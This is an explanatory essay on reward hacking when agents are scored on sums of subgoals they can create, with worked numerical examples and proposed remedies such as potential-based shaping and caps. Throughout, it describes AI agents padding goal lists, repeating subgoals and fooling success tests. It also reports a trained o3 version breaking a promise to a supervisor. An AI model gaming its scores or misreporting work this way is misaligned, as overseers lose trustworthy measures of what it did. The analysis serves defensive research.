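# Reward Hacking by Creating Easy Subgoals When an Agent Is Scored on a Sum

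## What it means to score an agent on subgoals it can create

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI agent a high score without producing the result its designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), whose title is another name for much the same thing, describes a robot arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which is much easier than stacking it. Many known cases resemble this one and come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and a training algorithm strengthens whatever raised the score.

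One form of reward hacking can arise whenever an agent earns points for each subgoal it completes and can also add its own subgoals. The agent can create many trivial subgoals and complete those instead of doing the work it was given. This can happen even when sensors are well placed and measurements are careful.

### Scores, goal lists and success tests

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and in current systems it is usually a trained neural network. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which compares policies under two reward functions. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy is what the agent optimises. The two rewards are hackable as a pair if some policy B scores higher than another policy A on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The definition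 does not require showing that training will arrive at B. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict standard because the path that training takes is hard to predict.

Their illustration is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms and earns the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the attic's true value is 1, the bedroom's is 1.5 and the kitchen's is 3, while the proxy gives one point per room. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom then earns 2 points and cleaning only the kitchen earns 1, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two together. Crude weights can still be harmless. If the kitchen were worth 2, the proxy would never rank two policies in the wrong order.

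The robot's score is an additive objective, a score formed by adding up a value for each subgoal the agent satisfies:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here n is the number of subgoals on the goal list, the set of subgoals that count towards the score at a given time. Each subgoal has a weight w, and s is 1 if the agent satisfies the subgoal and 0 if it does not. The success test determines s, and may be a piece of code, a comparison with a saved state, or a judgment by another model. A "subgoal" here is any item that earns points by itself, whether or not it serves a larger goal.

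Scoring an agent on a sum causes trouble even when the list of subgoals is fixed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on language models trained to give medical advice. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the criteria met. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care could add as much to the reward as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. Training raised a small model's score on this kind of checklist from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

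That model could only move its effort from hard items to easy ones. The problem changes when n depends on what the agent does. A subgoal is assigned if the designer or user put it on the list, and created if the agent did. If the designer cares only about assigned subgoals but the score counts everything, the definition of Skalse and colleagues applies almost directly. If all weights are 1, a policy that satisfies two assigned subgoals scores 2, and a policy that satisfies one assigned subgoal and five created ones scores 6.

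### Early examples

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a related problem in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which he called a "subgoal stomp": a subgoal overrides the larger goal, or supergoal, that it was supposed to serve. In his scenario, somebody asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to work on it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky thought this could happen if the AI didn't look far enough ahead to notice the conflict, or if its designer had made the proof a supergoal in its own right. The designer's mistake loses what he called the parent-goal context, such as the fact that a proof is only useful if there is someone to report it to. Scoring an agent on a sum repeats this mistake on a small scale, because each item earns its points separately, regardless of why it was wanted.

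A closer match is the example in *Subgoal Stomp*, LessWrong's wiki article on Yudkowsky's term. The example comes from the wiki's editors, not from Yudkowsky's discussion of subgoal stomps. A software manager pays a bonus for finding and fixing bugs, so her developers and quality engineers work together to produce as many easily found and fixed bugs as possible. They follow the scheme exactly as she specified it, but the software doesn't improve. The goal list here is the list of known bugs, and the people who earn the bonus can lengthen it.

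The best-known case in AI comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players generally assume the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

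The boat repeated existing subgoals rather than creating new ones. The game's designers placed the three targets, and the game put them back after every hit. A rule that rewarded each target only once would have stopped the circling, but it would not stop an agent that could place new targets, since the agent would be hitting each of them for the first time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon. An agent that can create its own subgoals does not depend on the layout in this way.

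Whether an agent is creating subgoals can depend on how its goals are listed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and so "may intentionally create work". If the goal list has one entry per mess, each spill the robot makes is a created subgoal. If the only entry is "the floor is clean", the robot is undoing and redoing that entry. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so anyone proposing a fix has to specify which kind of list the agent is scored on.

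### Where agents write their own subgoals

Reasoning steps are the most heavily studied case. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only the final answer. Standard reinforcement learning values a step by the sum of the rewards expected from that step onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Summation* that the range of this value therefore depends on the number of steps as well as the range of the reward. The language model being trained controls how many steps it writes, so each step is in effect a subgoal it creates, with the process reward model as the success test.

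In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), a model trained with step-level rewards filled its solutions with short steps containing unnecessary or meaningless information. These steps scored well but did not improve accuracy, and the reward did not limit how much the model could gain by adding more.

Delegation is a newer way for an agent to create subgoals. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a trained orchestrator that splits a task into subtasks and starts other agents, called sub-agents, to carry them out. The orchestrator's reward has one term for the quality of the final result, one for starting sub-agents and one for the rate at which they finish their subtasks. The paper warns of "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully. Kimi Team reduce the last two terms to zero during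 training.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 sub-agents and its successor, K2.6, up to 300. OpenAI's Codex supports parallel agent workflows and Anthropic's Claude Code hands subtasks to sub-agents, but neither company has disclosed how it trains these systems, so it is unclear whether their agents earn points for subtasks.

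In self-play training, an agent may create the whole task. One policy, the proposer, invents tasks and another, the solver, attempts them; often the two are the same network. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the solver makes several attempts at each task and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. The solve rate is the fraction marked right. A common reward for the proposer is one minus the solve rate, given only for tasks that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so the proposer gets no reward for trivial tasks.

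*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to scoring an agent on a sum over subgoals it creates. Its proposer explores a simulated environment, chooses a task and carries it out, recording each subtask only after completing it. Every subgoal it creates is therefore already satisfied when it is created. Part of the proposer's reward is a fixed weight times the number of subtasks it has recorded.

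As safeguards, the proposer also earns reward for tasks that the solver completes about half the time, and duplicate subtasks do not count. Two subtasks are duplicates if they produce the same change in the environment and their descriptions share much of their wording, so a sufficiently reworded duplicate would still count. A solver that fails the final task receives the fraction of subtasks it completed as its reward, so a longer list does not raise the maximum. Liu and colleagues report that the subtask reward led the proposer to combine steps relevant to the task, so their results are not evidence that padding occurred. But their work does show that researchers now train agents with a reward for each subgoal the agents write themselves.

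Whoever proposes a subgoal need not be the one who benefits from it, as the bug bonus suggests. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment with PAIRED, a method in which one agent designs challenges for two others and is rewarded with the difference between their scores. In a robotics version, the designer appeared to make the challenges easy for the agent whose success raised its reward and very hard for the other. The researchers never fully established how it told the two apart.

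### Four ways to raise the sum

Padding means raising n by adding easy created subgoals that do nothing for the assigned work. The meaningless reasoning steps are padding, and padding also happens outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model wrote critiques of answers and was rewarded for recall, roughly the share of a human's criticisms that it matched. Extra critiques could raise its reward but never lower it, so the model wrote far too many, and its performance on benchmarks got worse.

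An agent can also raise n by splitting one subgoal into several that the score counts separately. The parts may all be real work. An agent that repairs a program by reproducing the fault, finding the faulty line and writing the correction does nothing wrong by listing these as three steps. Splitting becomes a problem when some parts are much easier than others, because the agent can score on the easy ones and skip the rest. Cheng and colleagues show this in a nine-step response, in which three steps of preliminary thinking came before six steps of attempted solution. Under summed rewards, training made the thinking steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, so the model learned to think without solving the problem.

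An agent that undoes and redoes a subgoal can collect the same weight repeatedly without changing the list of subgoals. For the boat, the game reset the targets. Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II agents that earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to wait for the shields to recover and then attack again, when they could have destroyed the units and won. The critique-writing model also began to repeat identical critiques after its designers replaced recall with a measure that accounts for irrelevant critiques as well as missed ones, and trained it for longer.

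The fourth way is to weaken or fool the success test, so that s becomes 1 without the agent doing the work. One agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle, deep underground. It appeared to succeed 40 percent of the time, but Dharna and colleagues explain that it stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters at random. When a monster looked like the Oracle, the check passed. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a case that is partly padding, in which a language model attempted its assigned problem and then appended a different one, already solved. The reward model gave the whole response full marks.

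The discussion below is mainly about padding and splitting, because the power to create subgoals is what makes them possible. The other two also come up repeatedly, because an agent that can no longer gain from a longer list may still gain by repeating an old entry or getting bad work past the test.

### The running example

One numerical example lets us compare the repairs. An assistant has 31 hours and three assigned subgoals, such as faults to fix in a program. Each takes 10 hours, whether or not the attempt works, and succeeds with probability 0.6. The assistant can also add as many easy subgoals as it likes, such as listing the files in a folder. Each easy subgoal takes 0.1 hour to write and complete, and always succeeds.

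| Kind of subgoal | Number available | Hours each | Chance of success | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 3 | 10 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Easy, created by the assistant | No limit | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The user wants faults fixed and gets nothing from the file listings. The assistant serves the user best by attempting all three repairs, which fixes 1.8 faults on average and leaves one hour unused.

The example includes a spare hour to show that padding can inflate the score without harming the user. Ten easy subgoals fit into that hour, but the assistant can complete an eleventh only by giving up one of the repairs. Padding that takes time or effort away from assigned subgoals is called crowding out. The assistant has a strong incentive to do this, because under a plain sum an hour of file listings earns 10 points and an hour of repair work earns 0.06 on average.

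## Why a plain sum pays for easy subgoals

Under an additive objective, an agent with limited time can work out its best plan from one number for each subgoal. Suppose a subgoal takes c hours, succeeds with probability p and has weight w. Attempting it raises the expected score by pw, so each hour of work on it earns on average this many points:

pw / c

The agent should take subgoals in order of their rate, highest first, until its time runs out. This is the greedy method for the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable mix of items. The method can go slightly wrong when the items are large, because it may leave a gap that another mix would have filled. File listings take only six minutes each, so they leave almost no gap.

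Difficulty counts against a subgoal twice in this formula, because a hard subgoal usually takes longer and is less likely to succeed. A larger weight could make up for that, but a plain sum weights every subgoal equally. So the agent first does the subgoals that are quick and sure to succeed, and if it can always create more of them, it never gets to the rest.

In the running example, the rates are 0.06 for repairs and 10 for file listings. Skipping one repair leaves time for 100 listings, so the assistant loses an average of 0.6 points and gains 100.

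| Repairs attempted | File listings | Expected score | Faults fixed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 110 | 111.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 210 | 210.6 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 310 | 310 | 0 |

The score stops at 310 only because each listing takes a tenth of an hour. An assistant that wrote a script to do each one in a hundredth of an hour would score 3,100. If creating and completing a subgoal took no time and used no resources, the score would have no upper limit. Padding would then take no time away from the repairs, but the assistant would still have very little reason to do them, because 1.8 points make no practical difference to a total in the millions.

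### Spare time and crowding out

Padding in the spare hour doesn't harm the assigned work, but it makes the score hard to interpret. An assistant that fixed nothing and listed ten files would score 10, and one that fixed all three faults and listed no files would score 3. A training algorithm that compared those two attempts would reinforce listing files. Padding that doesn't harm the user at first can still teach the agent a habit that does a lot of harm later, on a job with no spare hour.

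Once crowding out starts, with the eleventh listing, the assistant can keep raising its score by padding further. In a sum, the three-hundredth listing adds as much as the first, so an assistant that gains by dropping one repair gains just as much by dropping the second and the third.

### Adding a reward for the outcome

A designer could try to outweigh the padding with a bonus, B, for each fault fixed. A repair takes ten hours and succeeds with probability 0.6, so the assistant spends 16.7 hours on average for every fault it fixes. In that time it could earn about 167 points by listing files. Repairing is the better choice only if a fixed fault is worth more than that. In general, the condition is

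w + B > rc / p

where w, c and p describe the assigned subgoal and r is the number of points per hour that the agent can earn from easy subgoals. Here the bonus has to be more than about 166 points, for a job that originally had a weight of 1.

The bonus has to be larger still if the designer awards it only when all three faults are fixed. The chance of that is 0.216, and the assistant gives up 298.2 points by doing the assigned work and padding only in the spare hour, so the bonus would have to exceed about 1,380 points.

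These numbers depend on things the designer may not know. If a repair succeeded with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6, the bonus for each fault would have to exceed 999. If the assistant found a way to list files ten times faster, the bonus would have to exceed about 1,665. A bonus large enough for ordinary faults may therefore be too small for the hardest ones, which are often those the user most needs help with. Even with a very large bonus, the assistant would still pad its score in its spare hour, since those ten points are still available.

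Reinforcement learning normally discounts rewards, counting later ones for less than earlier ones, and this usually makes the problem worse. The assistant collects its first point from file listings after six minutes but waits ten hours for a repair to succeed. If reward loses 1 percent of its value for each hour of delay, the bonus needed for each fault rises from 166 to about 174. At 10 percent, it rises to about 293.

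Discounting does help when the agent has no deadline and finishing the assigned work would end the episode. Without discounting, listing files forever would earn an unlimited total, so no finite bonus could make finishing worthwhile. With a discount of 10 percent an hour, listing files forever is worth only about 94 points, so a large enough bonus could make finishing the better choice.

The designer could also reward only the outcome. Adding easy subgoals would then earn nothing, but the agent would get no reward until it succeeded, so it would learn hard tasks slowly. Kimi Team compromises by shrinking the subtask rewards to zero during training, so the agent gets extra guidance early on and only the outcome is rewarded by the end.

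### When the incentive is absent

An agent that cannot add to the goal list has no incentive to pad it. A fixed list also limits how much the agent can earn from easy items. In the running example, a list with three repairs and ten file listings could never be worth more than 13 points. The agent may still spread its effort poorly, as the medical model did when it learned to collect easy criteria.

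A large enough penalty for creating a subgoal has the same effect. A file listing is certain to earn one point, so if creating one lost the assistant a point or more, it would have no reason to create any. The time a subgoal takes often isn't enough to deter the assistant. A listing takes six minutes, but the assistant has nothing else to do in the spare hour.

The success test could also count only subgoals that serve the assigned work. A file listing would then earn nothing unless it helped to fix a fault. This rules out padding by definition, but someone has to judge what serves the work, and the agent can still gain by splitting one task into several subgoals. The assistant could earn two points for reproducing a fault and finding the faulty line, which are real steps towards a repair, and then stop without making the repair.

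### Rewarding steps that do lead to the goal

Rewarding useful steps can do serious damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a small example in which a modest reward for a necessary step leads the agent to the worst possible result.

The agent moves between three states. The common state gives a reward of 0. The instrumental goal, which is only a means, gives −1. The terminal goal, which the designer wants the agent to reach, gives a large reward M. In each state the agent can try to move on or stay. A move out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent usually waits there for a long time. From the instrumental goal it can move straight to the terminal goal, and then it returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent achieves by always trying to move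 on.

Suppose the designer's reward function mistakenly gives M/20 for each step at the instrumental goal, with M = 200 and ε = 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. Under the mistaken reward function, an agent that keeps going round earns 210 points per round, or about 2.1 per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 10 per step. An agent that maximises this reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever. Its true reward there is −1 per step, while going round would have earned it nearly 2.

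The general result concerns reward functions that mix up the reward for being in a state with the value of being there, meaning the future reward that the state makes possible. Marklund and colleagues write a mistaken reward function r̂ as

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value of each state under the best policy, and c and k only change the scale. (This c is unrelated to the hours in the earlier formulas.) The number β measures how far the two have become mixed: near 0, r̂ is almost the true reward, and at 1 it is simply the value. They prove that for any minimum amount of mixing, however slight, the best policy under r̂ has the worst possible true reward once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

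The example is so sensitive because it has some high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and other states with a high value but a reward well below average that it can visit often. Repair work fits this description quite well if the success test rewards every repetition, because fixing a fault takes many hours and can happen only once, while the assistant can reproduce the same fault all day. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to appear in much more complicated settings but leave a general theorem for later work.

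A real agent behaved this way in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key that completes the level. Ibarz and colleagues trained the agent in 2018 with a learned reward function. The function gave a high reward for being at the top of the ladder, presumably because a good player who gets there is about to succeed. Completing the level would have ended the game and the supply of reward, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

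An objective can contain points for subgoals, such as climbing ladders, even if its designer never listed them. Marklund and colleagues trace this mistake to how systems learn rewards from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common method of reward learning assumes that people choose between two short clips of behaviour based only on the rewards within them. If people also consider what each clip will lead to, the method can learn to reward a means as if it were an end. In the simplest case, where people compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward is exactly the value function plus a constant.

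### How closely a score must match the designer's aim

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that a proxy reward can differ very little from the true reward before it becomes hackable. If an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives every policy the same value.

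In their cleaning robot example, the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. A proxy of one point per room is harmless if each policy either always or never cleans a given room. But a policy that cleans the kitchen nine times out of ten, and never cleans the other rooms, has an average true reward of 1.8 and an average proxy score of 0.9. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both. The proxy therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, although the weights have not changed.

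The theorem holds because expected reward is linear. It is the sum of each action's reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action. Small changes in these frequencies are enough to find two policies that two different reward functions rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not help. But if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, some imperfect but safe proxies always exist.

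A sum that includes created subgoals will almost always fail this test. If the score gives them any positive weight and the designer gives them none, the two rankings differ. In the running example, this happens even if a file listing is worth only 0.001 points. An assistant that lists 310 files scores 0.31, while one that attempts a single repair half the time scores 0.3, although only the second fixes anything.

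Yet this score would do little harm if the assistant actually maximised it. File listings would earn 0.01 points an hour and repairs 0.06, so the assistant would do best to attempt all three repairs and list files in the spare hour. Listings stop crowding out repairs once a listing is worth less than 0.006 points. A score can therefore be hackable under the strict definition and still lead a capable agent to do the right work. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and they suggest treating learned reward functions as aids to training rather than complete specifications to optimise.

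Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately flawed proxies in several environments. Reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Good results early in training are therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

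### A measured case: too many critiques

The most studied case of agents exploiting a summed score is language models that pad their reasoning with easy steps, but the critique-writing model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* shows the incentive more clearly. The model had to write criticisms and choose the better of two answers, and its designers wanted its correct choices to be based on sound criticisms.

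They had a good reason to consider recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model matched. They compared several ways of telling sound critiques from flawed ones on 49 examples that they had labelled by hand. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, recall was the most accurate at 94 percent, compared with 86 percent for F1, which also penalises irrelevant criticisms.

Recall stopped being a good measure once a model was trained on it. If a person makes four criticisms, a model that writes four and matches two has a recall of 0.5. If it writes twenty and matches all four, its recall rises to 1, although the other sixteen are irrelevant, while its F1 falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The trained model's reward rose as it wrote too many criticisms, but the paper gives no counts, so the size of the effect is unclear.

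The sum was limited because recall cannot exceed 1, but the model could still gain by writing more whenever it had missed a human criticism. When it later learned to repeat itself under F1, its responses became very long and its reward for critiques kept rising, while its reward for choosing the right answer fell. The designers responded by telling the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

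### From an incentive to behaviour

A trained agent may not follow an incentive in its objective. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the agent was doing when it earned reward, without necessarily making it want reward or even know what reward is. Alex Turner made this argument in 2022, and the essay *Physics of RL* describes the extreme case, in which an agent has memorised a table of good actions for every training environment. On this view, the assistant in the running example is not aiming for 310 points. If it never lists a file during training, it never earns a point for doing so, and training can't strengthen that behaviour.

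The argument is right about how training works, but it gives limited protection against padding because padding is easy to discover by accident. A single stray file listing earns a point within six minutes. The critique-writing model could learn to pad without any concept of recall, as long as it wrote a little more than usual in some attempts and those attempts earned more reward.

Whether an agent aims at reward matters more when it faces a scoring scheme it has not trained on. An agent with a habit of listing files may keep doing so when it no longer earns reward, and overlook other easy subgoals that do. An agent that thinks about how its work will be scored could notice on its first attempt that it can add easy subgoals to the list being scored. Researchers call an agent a reward-seeker if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the process that scores its work, will reward.

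Reward-seekers are hard to identify because they behave like well-intentioned models whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies follow the grader, its preferences are probably influencing the model. The researchers use training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

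They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The preferences concerned harmless matters such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed much less during training.

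A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. After reading documents that said the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time. When the documents reversed the two preferences, it broke its promise 9 percent of the time. An early version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time. So the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether honesty was described as earning reward, and this dependence had grown during training.

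Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right one, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tried it on models other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In a test of one coding style, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat may therefore make models more responsive to graders in general, though the size of the effect varies widely between models. None of these tests included a goal list the model could extend, so they provide only indirect evidence about padding.

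*Physics of RL* suggests why training might produce reward-seekers. In its mathematical model, an agent can earn reward through skills that suit one environment or by reasoning about what the grader will reward, and these two ways compete. If the reasoning gives an early advantage and carries over well between environments, practice in each one strengthens it in the others. The essay therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It presents this as a hypothesis, and its model makes some unrealistic assumptions, such as that improving at the task itself does not help an agent that reasons about the grader.

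*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such a framework could eventually help show whether a given training scheme is making padding more common, and why.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, however. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 results, but it is a reason not to assume that every trained agent will seek easy points.

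## Bounding the total: net progress, caps and the weakest step

Researchers who reward individual steps usually still add the rewards up. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the standard objective for step-level training as the expected total of the rewards for all K reasoning steps. A designer can stop this total from growing with K by rewarding only net progress, capping the reward for each step, or scoring the whole list of steps by its weakest one. Each rule reduces the incentive to pad the list with easy steps, but each can fail if the agent chooses what goes on the list.

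### Paying only for net progress

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the rest.

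Parr's (2024) lecture *Shaping* gives a similar example of a soccer robot. Its designers want it to score, but it rarely does so by chance, so they also reward it for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. The designers could reduce the reward for touching the ball, but Parr notes that the right balance is hard to find in practice.

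Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explained several such failures and gave a general remedy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. The agent's distance from the goal, with a minus sign, is one possible potential. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the following amount on top of its ordinary reward:

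F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. When γ is 1, later rewards count in full and the extra reward is the change in potential. This is a net-change reward, so the agent gains points when it makes progress and loses the same number when it undoes that progress.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper, shows the effect with small numbers. A bicycle can move forwards or backwards along a row of positions. Each move loses 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move forwards, moving forwards earns 2 points and moving back loses 1. The bicycle can then gain a point by going forwards and back, and without discounting it does best to repeat this forever. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, moving forwards still earns 2 points, but moving back loses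 4. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

The same cancellation works for any route. Without discounting, the extra rewards for moving through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials in the middle each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The total depends only on the first and last states, and a route that returns to its starting point earns nothing extra. With discounting, the γ in the definition of F makes the middle terms cancel too, and the total over N moves is γᴺ times the last potential, minus the first potential.

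Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward never changes which policies are best. Their proof uses the value of each action, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Adding F lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Klassen shows that adding F also lowers the value of following any policy from s by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy under the new reward is also nearly optimal under the old one.

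Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change except rescaling the original reward can make a bad policy look best in some environment. A designer who uses a different bonus therefore has to know something about the environment that rules this out.

This result explains why the mistaken rewards studied by Marklund and colleagues did so much damage, because the agent received a state's value again at every step it stayed there. A net-change reward is given only when the value changes, so an agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets nothing extra. The value function is an ideal potential because the learner can use it to see immediately which moves lead to reward. Parr's lecture includes a later finding that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as using those potentials as the learner's initial value estimates.

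A net-change reward would also have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from accumulating reward by circling. If the potential is the number of targets currently knocked down, the boat would lose a point each time the game put a target back and regain it by hitting that target again.

### Potentials that count created subgoals

Designers can build a potential from a list of subgoals. In an experiment that Klassen describes, an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. If n is the number of subgoals it has completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly, the potential is

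Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The potential rises by a fifth of t with each flag. Ng and colleagues report that potentials of this kind can greatly reduce the time an agent takes to learn. Such a potential is safe here because the designer placed the flags and the agent cannot add any. If the agent could plant flags beside itself and pick them up, it could keep increasing n and raising the potential.

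The cancellation cannot prevent this because it applies only when the agent returns to an earlier state. Completing a created subgoal adds to the agent's list of completed subgoals, so the agent is in a new state even if it is standing in the same place.

In the running example, suppose the potential is the number of satisfied subgoals on the list, including those the assistant created. The potential starts at 0. If the assistant spends all 31 hours listing files, the potential ends at 310, so the net-change reward is 310, the same as under a plain sum.

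For the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the incentive to make messes depends on what the potential counts. If it is minus the number of messes on the floor, the robot loses a point when it makes a mess and regains it by cleaning up. If it is the number of messes cleaned so far, the robot gains a point each time it spills something and cleans it up.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem that exists even when the agent cannot create subgoals. If an episode can end in different states, the last potential depends on the agent's actions and can change which policy is best. In his example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent should prefer the first, but with the extra reward it compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ and prefers the second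 whenever γ is above about 0.1.

He solves this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. Dropping the extra reward for the final move would not be enough, because the states just before the end could also have misleading potentials. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in another episode that continues past it.

In the running example, the assistant gains 310 points by listing files, and this rule takes all 310 back when its time runs out. The assistant also loses any points that the potential gave it for repairs, so the designer must reward repairs separately. If each fixed fault earns one extra point, the assistant's best plan is to attempt all three repairs, for an expected total of 1.8. The designer can therefore let the assistant write subgoals to guide its learning, as long as it keeps points only for assigned ones.

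The designer can also leave created subgoals out of the potential. The assistant then keeps the points for its repairs at the end of the episode, loses them if it undoes a repair, and earns nothing for file listings. Like the previous solution, this requires the designer to tell assigned subgoals from created ones.

Zeroing the last potential has a practical weakness, because the theorem describes the best policy, and training may take a long time to find that policy or stop before finding it. Parr warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration. An assistant that gains ten points an hour by listing files, and loses them only at the end, may spend much of its training learning that the points don't last.

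### Giving no credit for what was already true

An agent may also list subgoals that were already met before it began. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule that deals with this problem. It is a benchmark for reasoning in which new arguments can overturn earlier conclusions. In half of its twelve tasks, a model has to add premises, rules or preferences to an existing set of arguments so that particular claims become justified or overruled. A program then works out the status of every claim.

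If the model doesn't achieve everything the task requires, it can still earn up to 0.25 for partial progress. A goal it achieves counts as 1, and a goal it moves only to "undecided" counts as 0.4. A goal that already held at the start is left out of the average if it still holds, and counts as 0 if the model has broken it.

Suppose a task has three goals, one of which already holds. A model that achieves one of the other two and makes no progress on the third has an average of 0.5 and scores 0.125. If it also breaks the goal that already held, its average falls to one third and its score to about 0.083. A score that counted satisfied goals would give a model that did nothing one third of the marks.

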